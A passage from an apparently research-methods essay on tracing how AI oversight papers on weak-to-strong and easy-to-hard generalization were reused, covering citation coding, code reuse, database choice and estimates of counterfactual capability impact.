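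The theory greatly simplifies pretraining, and in the experiments the researchers trained only a final linear layer on top of each model. They also acknowledge that weak-to-strong generalization can occur without pretraining under special assumptions. Even so, the paper passes the design test more convincingly than the other three because it looks for the conditions under which supervision fails.

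### Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), first posted in October 2025, omits the oversight wording from its abstract and introduction. The abstract opens with a "promising paradigm for scaling large language models" and ends with a pathway towards AGI. The introduction contains the phrase "scaling the capabilities" of these models, and the conclusion contains "more effective capability transfer". The problem of supervising models that surpass experts appears only in the related-work section.

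The method, ConG, compares a weak model before and after training on preferences, and favours words that became more likely. It gives each candidate word this score:

score = (1 − α) × log(probability after / probability before) + α × log(probability after)

Suppose preference training raises one word's probability from 10% to 30% and another's from 40% to 50%. With α at 0.5 and natural logarithms, the first word scores about −0.05 and the second about −0.23. The method picks the first word, although the trained weak model gives the second a higher probability. The strong model trains on answers generated this way, then learns to prefer them to its own.

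With a 3-billion-parameter supervisor, ConG raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on two tests of chatbot answers from 35.2 to 52.7. A GPT-4 model judged the answers against reference answers, which came from the same model on one test and from an earlier GPT-4 model on the other. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics fell slightly, from 71.8% to 71.4% on MMLU and from 80.4% to 80.2% on GSM8K. ConG therefore reports no gain on these two benchmarks, although it uses the most ambitious language about AGI, while the paper that opens with superalignment reports a large gain. ConG still counts as capability research because the judged tests measure general usefulness.

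ConG's results have no ceiling. The supervisor learned its preferences from answers ranked by an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers could have trained the 7-billion-parameter model directly on answers ranked by the same reward model and used its score as a ceiling. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether using a weaker supervisor lowered the model's score. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 report also lacks a ceiling.

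The design is partly present, since the strong model received no reliable labels directly. The researchers also varied the sizes of both models and found smaller gains when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. A lenient coder might accept this as a search for failures, but the paper doesn't identify a point where the gains disappear, so it fails the test as worded here.

| Paper | What the supervisor lacks | What is measured | What leads the abstract | Wording | Design |
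|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Skill at mathematics | Correct answers to hard questions | Difficulty of supervising superhuman models | Kept | Kept |
| Ye and colleagues | Size and accuracy | Safety, toxicity and legal scores | Importance of alignment with human values | Kept | Kept |
| Shi and colleagues | Reliable answers to hard questions | Mathematics accuracy and PGR | Alignment on tasks people cannot evaluate | Kept | Kept |
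| Yao and colleagues | Size and accuracy | Prediction of preferred answers | Role of pretraining | Kept, in the introduction | Kept |
| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | Ability to write consistently good answers | A model's judgement of chatbot answers | Scaling of language models | Dropped | Dropped, narrowly |

None of the five papers keeps the oversight wording but drops the oversight design. Such a paper might open by discussing superhuman systems and then train on answer keys for every hard problem, which is close to what *Safetywashing* warns about. The five papers were hand-picked, so they can't show how common this is.

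### "Easy-to-hard" before safety research

*DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026), a paper on puzzles, uses the design without the oversight wording. It trained networks on 9 by 9 mazes and tested them on mazes of up to 31 by 31. Ordinary training worked almost perfectly at 13 by 13 but averaged 73.9% at the largest size, where results varied widely between runs. The DART method, which rewards answers close to the correct one and adds a second network to judge them, reached 99.9%.

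The networks had no solutions for the larger mazes, and the researchers measured where ordinary training failed, so the study passes the design test. But its stated aim is better puzzle solving, and anyone can check a path through a maze. The design alone shows only that oversight researchers might be able to use this kind of experiment, not that the study has an oversight purpose.

Tran and colleagues also call their subject "easy-to-hard generalization". The phrase is older than the safety-framed seed papers of 2024, so finding Tran and colleagues' paper by searching for it wouldn't show that the paper descends from them. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues' *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) has a section heading stating that recurrent networks "can generalize from easy to hard problems", and its code is named "easy-to-hard". These networks apply the same block of computation repeatedly.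 Schwarzschild and colleagues trained them on easy examples of three kinds of problem, then let them run for more repetitions on harder examples. The networks did better than ordinary ones that could not take extra steps.

The idea had other names too, so a search for "easy-to-hard" would miss much of the work on it. *Evolutionary Training and Abstraction Yields Algorithmic Generalization of Neural Computers* (2021) reports networks that learned 11 algorithms from simple cases. For most of the algorithms, every run worked perfectly up to complexity level 1,000. A 2022 follow-up to Schwarzschild's work used "logical extrapolation" in its title. The Neural Turing Machine of 2014 learned to copy and sort short sequences and could then handle much longer ones.

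To check descent, a coder can pair the phrase with the reference attached to it:

1. Find where the paper introduces the phrase, and copy the references given there.
2. Identify which earlier work supplied the model, data and method.
3. If the two disagree, use the source of the method to establish descent, and record the other reference as background.

In their introduction, Tran and colleagues cite Schwarzschild's 2021 paper for the phrase. That paper also gave them their maze and chess tests and one of their two types of network. In their related-work section, they instead cite Sun and colleagues for the phrase. They write that the challenge "has motivated research" on learning algorithms, and then list systems from 2014 and 2016, long before Sun's paper. A coder who saw only that passage would wrongly conclude that Sun's paper led to this research. Tran's method builds on Schwarzschild's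 paper, and the citation of Sun is background.

Yang and colleagues cite the papers by Hase and Sun for the phrase, so the reference leads to safety-framed research. But they describe the topic as learning complex tasks from human labels on easier ones, and classify it as semi-supervised learning, an old branch of machine learning that trains on a few labels and much unlabelled data. Their description omits the oversight reason for easy-to-hard research. A coder can therefore use the phrase and its reference to establish where an idea came from, but still has to check whether the citing paper keeps the oversight purpose. *Generative Verifiers* is an easier case because it cites Sun for the finding itself.

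Even a correct reference may not identify the immediate source. Sun and colleagues cite four references for the phrase, including the paper by Burns, and a later team could have found the phrase through any of them.

### How much the wording matters

The case against relying on wording is that researchers write for particular readers. They would open a paper differently for a conference on learning theory than for one on language models, and a short abstract leaves little room for motives. A classifier that used only titles and abstracts, like the one behind the 2026 conference tracker, might not detect an oversight purpose in the paper by Yao and colleagues, even though that paper has more information about when weak supervision fails than the pilot study whose abstract is mostly about alignment.

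The abstract of *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* mentions AGI, so the paper's emphasis looks like a choice rather than a result of limited space. But its experiments could still help with oversight. The researchers tested the confidence loss from Burns and colleagues as a rival method, and it lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score from 35.2 to 25.3. The confidence loss suits yes-or-no questions, and this test on written answers shows that it may hurt performance on other tasks.

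Oversight wording in a later paper is also not reliable evidence that the paper keeps the oversight purpose, because superalignment is a recognized topic with its own funding and a sentence about superhuman models is easy to write. The million lines of code in the pilot study have little to do with sorting prompts by GPT-2, and Shi and colleagues mention deception but report no results on it. Neither example shows bad faith, since researchers commonly explain why a field exists before describing a small experiment within it. Burns and colleagues also used small models in place of people.

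A paper's design deserves more weight than its wording because other researchers can use the design whatever the motive behind it. A ceiling shows how much weak supervision loses, and a reported failure shows which methods to avoid. Wording is still worth recording because changes over time would show how the field presents itself. If later papers increasingly mentioned AGI instead of supervision in their opening sentences but kept the same experiments, the field's stated purpose would have changed more than its methods.

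### Counting the papers that help oversight

To judge whether publishing the seed paper was worthwhile, a trace has to count citing papers that improved the understanding of supervision as well as those that advanced capabilities. If it counted only capability papers, every citing paper would either add to the seed paper's apparent harm or be ignored, and no benefit could offset that harm.

Some of these papers will have unimpressive results. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares seven methods, with GPT-2 supervising Qwen2.5-7B. Average PGR was 29.5% for ordinary training and 29.8% for RAVEN, the best method. Two others averaged −69.9% and −167.6%, so their students did worse than the supervisor. The comparison offers little to someone who wants a stronger Qwen model, but it is useful for oversight because it shows that combining several weak models in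 the wrong way can make results worse.

Suppose coders find 30 papers that use a seed paper's method. The table divides these imaginary papers by result and design.

| | Oversight design kept | Oversight design dropped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability paper | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Other paper | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Two-thirds of the uses went to capability research, but 12 of those 20 papers also kept the oversight design, so the capability total is incomplete on its own. Subtracting the 15 oversight papers from the 20 capability papers would be wrong because 12 papers belong to both groups, and because it would treat every paper as equally important. One careful study of when supervision fails could matter more than a dozen small benchmark gains, and one widely adopted training method could matter more than either. Readers can use the full table to weight the papers themselves.

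## Use without citation, and citation without use

A citation trace undercounts use when researchers draw on a seed paper without citing it, or cite it without mentioning what they took from it. Researchers also cite papers they have barely looked at, which inflates the count. These errors are unlikely to cancel out. Uncited use is probably most common inside AI companies, which do a lot of capability research and publish only some of it, while citations without use appear in published papers. A trace is therefore likely to understate use in capability research in particular.

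### Ideas that lose their source

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. Engineers, for example, use calculus without citing Newton or Leibniz. The most successful ideas lose the most citations this way. A fall in yearly citations of Burns and colleagues could therefore mean either that researchers had abandoned weak-to-strong generalization or that they had come to treat it as common knowledge.

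One way to check is to count the papers that use the phrase "weak-to-strong generalization" each year and record what share cite the 2023 paper. If the phrase stays common while that share falls, absorption is the more likely explanation. Some of the missing citations will have gone to later papers, as when HiAR-ICL cited Yang and colleagues for the idea.

Company work is harder to check. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 report names the inspiration for one step of its training, but many product announcements describe no training method and have no reference list, so a missing citation there is not evidence for or against use.

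### What public code shows

Sun and colleagues released their code in a public repository called easy-to-hard, so other teams can build on their work without discussing it in a paper. In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on its own solutions to mathematics problems. In each of nine rounds, the model wrote 64 solutions per problem, and the researchers trained it on those that scored well on a combination of the answer key and a step-by-step verifier. Their new idea was to adjust the variety of the solutions and the strictness of the filter between rounds. The model solved 27.8% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 24.4% for the best rival method, and the researchers claim better performance in the abstract, so this is a capability paper.

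The paper cites Sun and colleagues three times. One citation supports the general point that a reward can help select good solutions, another gives an example of training that goes through every problem in each round, and the third, in an appendix, supports the choice of 500 test problems. None of these citations is for code. But in *B STaR*, the paper's code repository, the team writes, "Our code builds upon" easy-to-hard and a second repository from the same account. Someone who read only the paper would probably label two of the citations as background and the third as use of a test set. They would include the paper in the trace but miss the code, which is the largest thing it borrowed.

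The files also show that Zeng and colleagues reused the code but dropped the experimental design, aimed at oversight, for which Sun and colleagues had written it. In one script, a comment signed "zhiqings", apparently Zhiqing Sun, concerns a reward of 0.25 for problems whose answers are marked "Unavailable". This looks like the original provision for hard problems without labels. The option is switched off in that script, and Zeng and colleagues used answer keys for all 11,500 of their training problems.

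Reusing code doesn't mean the code caused the benchmark gain. Zeng and colleagues also ran the same kind of training without their adjustments, and that model scored 23.2%. Both runs presumably used the borrowed code, so it may have saved the team work without explaining the difference in scores. Some of the code may also be older than easy-to-hard. The repository includes an answer-checking program called "grader", and Sun and colleagues' paper links to a program of the same name that OpenAI had released with PRM800K.

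An automatic search of software dependencies would miss this case because it relies on each project's list of required packages. For one language-model project, the software index Ecosyste.ms lists five packages, all general machine-learning tools. The *B STaR* repository has no such list, and easy-to-hard is a set of files that people copy and edit. Searching the repositories' introductory pages for links to the seed paper's code, and the files for distinctive comments, works better. Neither search covers companies' private code.

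Sun and colleagues' trained models are public too. In mid-2026, four of the models on ScalableMath, their account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, showed counts of 6, 9, 21 and 2, which appear to be monthly downloads. The highest count is for the verifier that scores each step, which is easy to try because ScalableMath provides short code for running it. Few people seem to have still been using these models two years after their release, but the counts don't show how many used them in 2024, and they leave out teams that trained their own verifiers, as Zeng and colleagues did.

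### Researchers who change employers

A researcher can take a method to a new employer without citing a paper or copying a file. The affiliations on Sun and colleagues' paper don't show where they worked later. According to IQ.wiki, an unofficial online encyclopedia, Zhiqing Sun joined OpenAI in June 2024, contributed to its deep research and ChatGPT agent projects, and moved to Meta in July 2025.

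A trace should treat a researcher's reported new job as a lead until a company page or the researcher's own page confirms it. Even a confirmed job would not show that deep research or ChatGPT agent uses verifiers trained on easy problems, because the researcher may be applying other skills and the new team may already have its own method. Better evidence would be a technical report that names the researcher and describes training a verifier on easy problems to judge hard ones. If only the employment dates are known, the trace can record a possible route but should not count it as a use.

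The *B-STaR* paper has a more direct company connection, since two of its six authors worked at Tencent. Company researchers therefore worked on a project that includes code based on Sun and colleagues' work, but this doesn't show that Tencent used the code in a product.

### Copied and unread references

Citations can also overstate use. In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate how many people read the papers they cite. They examined a well-known physics paper with about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Many people are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, so most of the repeats must have come from copying someone else's reference list.

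Their simplest calculation assumes that each new misprint came from someone who had the original paper, and each repeat from someone who had not read it:

share of citers who read the paper ≈ different misprints / all misprinted citations = 45 / 196 ≈ 23%

They concluded that only about 20% of citers had read the original. The main objection is that a researcher might read a paper carefully and then copy its reference from a colleague's list to save typing. Misprinted citations were also less than 5% of the total, and people who copy misprints may be less careful than other citers. The study is good evidence that copying was common in that literature, but the 20% figure shouldn't be applied to citations of weak-to-strong research.

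Misprints are even less informative now that researchers download references as ready-made files. Sun and colleagues' reference list has two entries for the same 2021 paper on verifiers, one naming more authors than the other. Two such files were probably combined, so the duplicate is not evidence of who read the paper. A program used to trace citations might also count it as a second citation.

Other empty citations have social causes. Researchers may cite people who are likely to review their paper, or add a reference because a reviewer asked for it. These citations usually look like ordinary background, so a coder cannot reliably identify them. Counting only method use would remove most of them, but it would also remove *B-STaR* unless the coder checked its repository.

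Self-citations need a separate label because many reflect real use. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Junxian He, one of their co-authors, to explain why easy problems could supply too many of the training solutions. The citation has a clear purpose, but it doesn't show that the earlier idea spread to another group. Researchers can mark every citing paper that shares an author with the seed paper and report totals with and without those papers.

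Language models are a newer source of error because they can generate references to papers that don't exist. These references won't raise a seed paper's total unless a database wrongly matches them to it, which could happen if the model combines the seed paper's title with the wrong authors. Comparing the title, authors and year with the original catches this. A reference to a real paper that a language model suggested and nobody read is harder to detect, because it would look like any other background citation.

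### Which papers a database finds

The choice of database affects both kinds of error. The table compares the three main free options.

| | Google Scholar | Semantic Scholar | OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Broadest, including preprints, theses and reports found online | Preprints and published papers | Preprints and published papers, but reference lists can be missing |
| Several versions of a paper | Usually grouped | Usually merged | Merged when the match succeeds |
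| Citation contexts | Not supplied as data | Supplied for many papers | Not supplied |
| Automated access | No official service | Yes | Yes, including the full database |

Semantic Scholar is the most convenient starting point for coding citation functions because it supplies the sentences in which each citation appears. Searching Google Scholar can then show how many citing papers Semantic Scholar missed.

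Researchers often cite the preprint of a paper that has since appeared at a conference, so a trace needs to match versions. Sun and colleagues revised their March 2024 preprint in December and published the paper at NeurIPS that year. *B-STaR*, by Zeng and colleagues, cites the preprint. If a database keeps separate records for the two versions, a trace that starts from the conference record will miss *B-STaR*. A trace can also count a citing paper twice if that paper has two records. The safest procedure is to collect the citations of every version of the seed paper, then merge records of citing papers that have the same title and first author.

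Leaving out preprints avoids some double counting, but it also removes the newest work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, excluded them from a study of conference papers and acknowledged that this could miss recent trends. They searched Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and OpenReview for the abstracts of 49,725 papers and found 97.7% of them. NeurIPS papers accounted for 801 of the 1,121 missing abstracts, so a classifier that relied on abstracts would lose more papers from NeurIPS than from the other conferences.

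### What co-authorship adds

Co-authorship shows who has worked together, whether or not they cite each other. Roytburg and Miller used it to measure how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics research, which they describe as focused on present harms such as bias. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Papers that matched only one field's keywords counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5% counted as mixed. They classified each researcher the same way, using all of that person's papers in the set.

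Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. The overall figure is higher than both because each cross-community link counts against both groups but only once in the overall total. With 1,000 cross-community links, for example, the two lower percentages imply about 2,774 links within safety and 2,145 within ethics, so 4,919 of 5,919 links, or 83.1%, are within one community.

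This match suggests that the calculation left out links to mixed researchers, who made up 51% of the network. If so, the 83.1% covers only collaborations between specialists, and the two communities may be less separate than it implies.

The study also found that a few well-connected researchers linked the communities. The top 5% lay on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results concern researchers.) Much of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, because randomly reassigning the labels still gave 86.4%.

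None of these figures measures the separation between safety and capability research, because the filter removed papers that concerned neither safety nor ethics, which includes most capability papers. A safety researcher who also published ten papers on improving mathematics scores could still appear to work only on safety and have no capability collaborators. Applying the method to weak-to-strong research would require adding capability papers as a third group and including all the publications of the seed papers' authors. The results could then show whether those authors began working with capability teams after the seed paper appeared.

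Even that co-authorship network would miss some borrowing. Zeng and colleagues built on Sun and colleagues' code, though the two groups have no author in common. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship partly because citations are a noisy sign of influence, but they note that co-authorship doesn't capture the influence of reading someone's work.

### Combining the evidence

Comparing the wording of methods sections can reveal borrowing that a citation leaves unclear. Zeng and colleagues describe almost the same division of the MATH problems as Sun and colleagues, with 500 for testing, 500 for validation and 11,500 for training. A text-matching program could flag the two passages for a person to compare. The match wouldn't show where the division came from, because both teams credit earlier papers for the test set. Text matching also misses teams that adopt an idea and describe it in their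 own words.

Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how much use both have missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations:

estimated total = (number found by first search × number found by second search) / number found by both

Suppose that reading citations finds 20 papers that use a seed paper, searching code finds 12, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 12 / 6, or 40. Together the searches found 26 different papers, so they missed about 14. The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a paper more likely to be on the other. Teams that credit borrowed code probably also cite more carefully, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The estimate also covers only work that the searches could have found, so it excludes private use inside companies.

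Interviews may be the only way to trace private use, although confidentiality agreements will prevent some people from answering. The interviewer should first ask which earlier work influenced a particular verifier or training method, and only then mention the seed paper, because naming it first could prompt people to give it credit. Dated notes or design documents can help confirm the answer if the company allows their use.

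## Whether the capability gain would have come anyway

A seed paper's counterfactual impact is the difference between the capability progress that happened and what would have happened without the paper. Even a complete record of who used the paper would not be enough to measure this, because a team that borrowed a method from Sun and colleagues might otherwise have found it elsewhere, invented it a few months later, or managed just as well with something else.

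Getting from a citation to an effect on leading AI systems takes four premises:

1. The citing paper used an idea from the seed paper.
2. Its gain depended on that idea.
3. Nobody else would soon have supplied the idea.
4. The gain reached leading systems.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, so doubt about any one of them weakens it. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Someone who finds each premise plausible should therefore still think the conclusion is probably false.

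The table applies the premises to three papers with a fairly clear connection to a seed paper.

| Premise | NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 report | *Generative Verifiers* | *B-STaR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the seed paper | Yes, as an inspiration | Yes, for a voting technique older than the seed paper | Yes, for code |
| Gain depended on it | Unknown, since other supervision was also present | Unlikely for most of the gain | Unlikely, since the rival method probably ran on the same code |
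| No early substitute | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful, since the team could have written its own code |
| Reached leading systems | Reached NVIDIA's own released models | Unknown | Unknown |

None of the three passes all four tests. NVIDIA comes closest on the fourth, because its report describes how it trained models that it released. For the other two, the evidence would have to be a company's description of how it trained a leading system. The third premise is easier to investigate, because other people's papers have dates.

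### Verifiers before March 2024

Testing the third premise requires a specific idea. A good candidate is Sun and colleagues' finding, posted in March 2024, that a verifier trained on easier math problems can pick out correct solutions to harder ones.

Verifiers were well established by then. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and trained verifiers on it. They had a language model write many solutions to each training problem and labelled each one by comparing its final answer with an answer key. *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) credits the 2021 paper's best-of-n selection from 100 candidates with a 20% boost in accuracy, and calls that paper a direct inspiration.

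Liu and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, wanted a small language model to score above 80% on GSM8K. They had GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million practice problems with solutions written as short Python programs. After training on these, a model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 68.2% of the test problems. They then trained a second model of the same size as a verifier, using GSM8K's training set of about 7,000 problems. When this verifier chose among 48 answers to each question, the score rose to 81.5%.

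GPT-3.5, which had written the practice problems, scored only 77.4%. So a paper about small models reported a student system outperforming its teacher in December 2023, the same month Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong generalization. The parallel is loose, because the teacher was generally more capable than the student and the verifier learned from correct answers. Still, the result weakens the argument that NVIDIA could only have got the idea of surpassing a teacher from OpenAI's safety team.

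Other groups were working on verifiers too. The comparison table in *TinyGSM* includes OVM, a 2023 system that scored 84.7% on GSM8K by using a 7-billion-parameter verifier to choose among 100 answers from a model of the same size. The *TinyGSM* model would have scored 94% if its verifier had always picked a correct answer when there was one among 32 tries. That figure gave readers an obvious reason to keep working on verifiers, because it showed how much a better one might add.

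These results still concern verifiers used on the same kind of problem they were trained on. The first step towards harder mathematics came from Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, a February 2024 paper from Mila (an AI institute in Montreal), Microsoft Research, the University of Edinburgh and Google DeepMind. Earlier methods in which a model trains on its own solutions had kept the correct ones and thrown the rest away. V-STaR uses both:

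1. The model writes 16 solutions to each training problem, and an answer key shows which are correct.
2. The correct solutions go into the training data for the next version of the model.
3. All the solutions, right and wrong, go into the training data for a verifier.
4. After three rounds, the verifier learns from pairs made up of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique other researchers had developed to teach chatbots which answers people prefer. V-STaR beat earlier self-training and verifier methods by 6 to 17 percentage points on mathematics.

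Hosseini and colleagues trained their mathematics models only on GSM8K, then also tested them on 150 problems from MATH, a transfer from grade-school to competition mathematics. The problems were all from Level 1, MATH's easiest level, which Sun and colleagues treated as easy, and all had plain numbers as answers. With so few problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The February date may not apply to the transfer test, since researchers often add experiments when they revise; the first posted version would show whether it does.

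| Date | Paper | Verifier trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cobbe and colleagues | GSM8K | GSM8K |
| December 2023 | Liu and colleagues | GSM8K | GSM8K |
| February 2024 | Hosseini and colleagues | GSM8K | GSM8K, and 150 Level 1 problems from MATH |
| March 2024 | Sun and colleagues | MATH, levels 1 to 3 | 500 MATH problems from all levels |
| August 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | GSM8K | GSM8K, and 500 MATH problems from all levels |

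The timeline shows that the seed paper can't be credited with verifiers in general, since a capability team could have learned to have a verifier pick the best of many answers from any of several earlier papers. Someone would probably also have tried verifiers on hard competition problems before long. But none of the earlier papers in the table shows that a verifier trained without solutions to hard problems can still choose well among answers to them, and we can't tell from the dates how long it would have taken someone else to find that result.

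Zhang and colleagues' *Generative Verifiers* trained a verifier on GSM8K and tested it on all levels of MATH five months after Sun and colleagues' paper. It cites that paper, so it isn't an independent discovery. But two of its researchers, Arian Hosseini and Rishabh Agarwal, had also worked on V-STaR, which likewise trained verifiers on GSM8K and tested them on MATH. They would probably have run the larger test anyway. If so, they had nearly reached the finding by themselves, and five months is a reasonable guess for the longest the field would have waited for it.

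Like the capability gains, the benefits for oversight should be discounted if they would have come anyway. Shi and colleagues found in 2025 that keeping only the labels on which a weak model is consistent discards the hard questions. Liu and colleagues had already decided against filtering GPT-3.5's solutions this way, because its answers were consistent only on easy problems. An early version of one of their models scored about 50% on the GSM8K test but more than 87% on the generated questions with consistent answers.

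### Measuring impact as time

Most useful ideas eventually have a substitute, so asking how much later a capability gain would have come is more informative than asking whether it would have come at all. A seed paper's impact is then the size of the gain multiplied by the time until something equally good appears.

Suppose a seed paper gives capability teams a method worth five points on a benchmark, and an equally good method would have appeared four months later without it. The paper's impact is a five-point lead for four months, or 20 point-months. It has no further impact after that, even if people cite it for ten more years. Now suppose the method arriving after four months is worth only three points, and a full equivalent takes 12 months. The lead is then five points for four months and two points for the next eight, so the impact is 5 × 4 + 2 × 8, or 36 point-months.

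Nobody will know the delay exactly, so it is better to assign probabilities to several possible delays than to guess one. If the substitute has a 50% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of taking nine months and a 20% chance of taking two years, the expected delay is nine months. More than half of that comes from the two-year case. Finding quick substitutes for several ordinary ideas is therefore weak evidence about the average delay, which depends heavily on the few ideas that nobody else was close to.

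Some safety researchers reject the argument that advancing capabilities matters little if others would soon have done the same. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes a version of it from Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and had written that it was becoming "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". Conjecture answers that research is not an efficient market, because few people worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT, commercial pressure was weak, and what seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to others.

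The post's example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning. According to the post, a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known, and this gap drastically slowed progress. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the technique spread once models were good enough to benefit from it and that the delay had almost no effect. The disagreement matters for tracing citations because an idea can exist for years before the teams that could use it notice it. This is less of a problem for verifiers, because researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had all published on them by February 2024.

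Conjecture's second objection is that small gains compound, so a slight advance today becomes a large one later. A reply in the discussion under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* points out that this doesn't follow from exponential growth. If capability *C* grows at a rate proportional to its current level, then:

dC/dt = kC, so C(t) = C₀ × e^(kt)

An idea that raises capability by a fraction *x* moves the field forward along this curve by:

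time gained = ln(1 + x) / k

As an illustration, if capability doubles every year and an idea adds 5%, the idea saves about 0.07 years, or 26 days. The difference in capability between the histories with and without the idea keeps widening, but the lead stays at 26 days. The lead in time stays constant on any growth curve where the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. The number to estimate is the substitute delay, which is how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress.

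The lead can grow if the idea makes later progress faster, for instance by attracting money. Conjecture gives the example of a discovery that brings in an extra $2 billion of investment, which compounds at 20% a year to about $12.4 billion after ten years. This is a better argument than the one from exponential growth, and it may well apply to a discovery that impresses investors, but a gain of a few points on MATH from a 7-billion-parameter model probably wouldn't impress them.

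The lead can also shrink. According to another comment in the same discussion, faster progress now leads to slower progress later, because investment, computing power and the training of new researchers all take time. The commenter's rough guess is that making AI look a year more advanced today brings the timeline forward by only half a year. A different commenter described unpublished work at the research group AI Impacts that found no sign that a large advance affected the later rate of progress in AI and other technologies. That would suggest leads persist, but the commenter called the work "super preliminary".

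Conjecture also argues that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher reasons that someone else would have done the work. The substitute for one safety paper may be another safety paper. The papers by Hase and Sun, for example, overlap so much that history might have changed little without one of them, but more without both. Anyone tracing citations should therefore state whether they are imagining history without one paper or without the entire line of safety research. *TinyGSM* and V-STaR are useful here because neither gives the oversight of advanced AI as its reason for training verifiers, so they would remain in both cases.

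### Evidence closer to cause

The most direct test of the second premise is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method to see how much it contributed. Liu and colleagues report that their model scored 13.3 points higher with the verifier, but it also had 48 attempts at each question instead of one. They found that taking the most common of several answers, which uses extra attempts but no verifier, didn't help much, so most of the gain seems to come from the verifier.

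V-STaR has a tighter comparison. It generates 16 solutions per problem in each of three rounds, or 48 in total, so Hosseini and colleagues also trained a version on 48 solutions per problem generated in a single round. Both versions use the same amount of data, so any difference between them comes from repeating the process.

If a paper borrowed the combined verifier of Sun and colleagues, the most informative ablation would replace that verifier with the ordinary 2021 kind and keep the number of answers fixed. This would show how much the seed paper added to what was already available, which also bears on the third premise. Most citing papers don't include this test, because researchers compare their new method with its rivals and have little reason to examine a borrowed component. If the code is public, someone conducting a trace could run the experiment.

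Matched controls can help where ablations are missing. This means pairing each capability paper that used the seed paper with one that didn't but has a similar date, base model, benchmark and computing budget. In a hypothetical case where the papers that used it gained an average of 4.0 points over their baselines and the controls gained 3.5, the seed paper might account for half a point of the 4.0-point gain.

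The comparison could be biased in either direction. Teams that cite widely may be better at research, which would make the seed paper look more useful than it was. Some of the controls may have used the paper's idea without citing it, which would make it look less useful than it was. Comparing the same teams' gains before and after the seed paper appeared removes part of the first bias but none of the second.

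Seed papers can have controls too. V-STaR is a natural control for the paper by Sun and colleagues, since it appeared a month earlier and trains verifiers on mathematics, but doesn't give oversight as a reason. If capability teams used the two papers about equally often, a safety motive would seem to make little difference to how often they use a verifier paper. The match is far from perfect, because Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote V-STaR and it trains the answering model differently. A dozen such pairs would be more convincing evidence.

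Interviewers can ask a team directly whether it would have made the gain without the cited work. Useful questions cover dates and plans, such as when the team first ran the experiment and what it would have used instead. Zhang and colleagues, for example, could say whether they had planned the test on MATH before March 2024.

Studies of simultaneous discovery look for several groups that reached the same result independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately, including calculus. A similar study of weak supervision would collect papers that appeared within, say, six months of a seed paper and report the same finding. It would then exclude those that cite the seed paper, share an author with it or thank its authors. If many remain, the substitute delay was probably short.

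The count can understate or overstate how common simultaneous discovery is. Researchers often drop or change a project when they see that someone else has published their idea, so some near-duplicates never appear. Ogburn and Thomas compiled a long list of simultaneous discoveries, but to show how common these are, they would also have needed a list of discoveries that had only one discoverer.

### Applicants just above and below the line

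Whether a grant caused research is a separate question from whether the research caused a capability gain, and the first question can be answered with a better-tested method. Funders often rank applicants and pay for those above a cut-off. Applicants just above the cut-off are usually very similar to those just below it, so a difference in what they do later is probably due to the money. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

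Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They found that a standard research grant, worth roughly $1.7 million, led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Their explanation is that many researchers who just missed an NIH grant found money elsewhere. Counting papers that thank the NIH would have overstated the grants' effect, because it would have credited them with all the work the funded researchers published.

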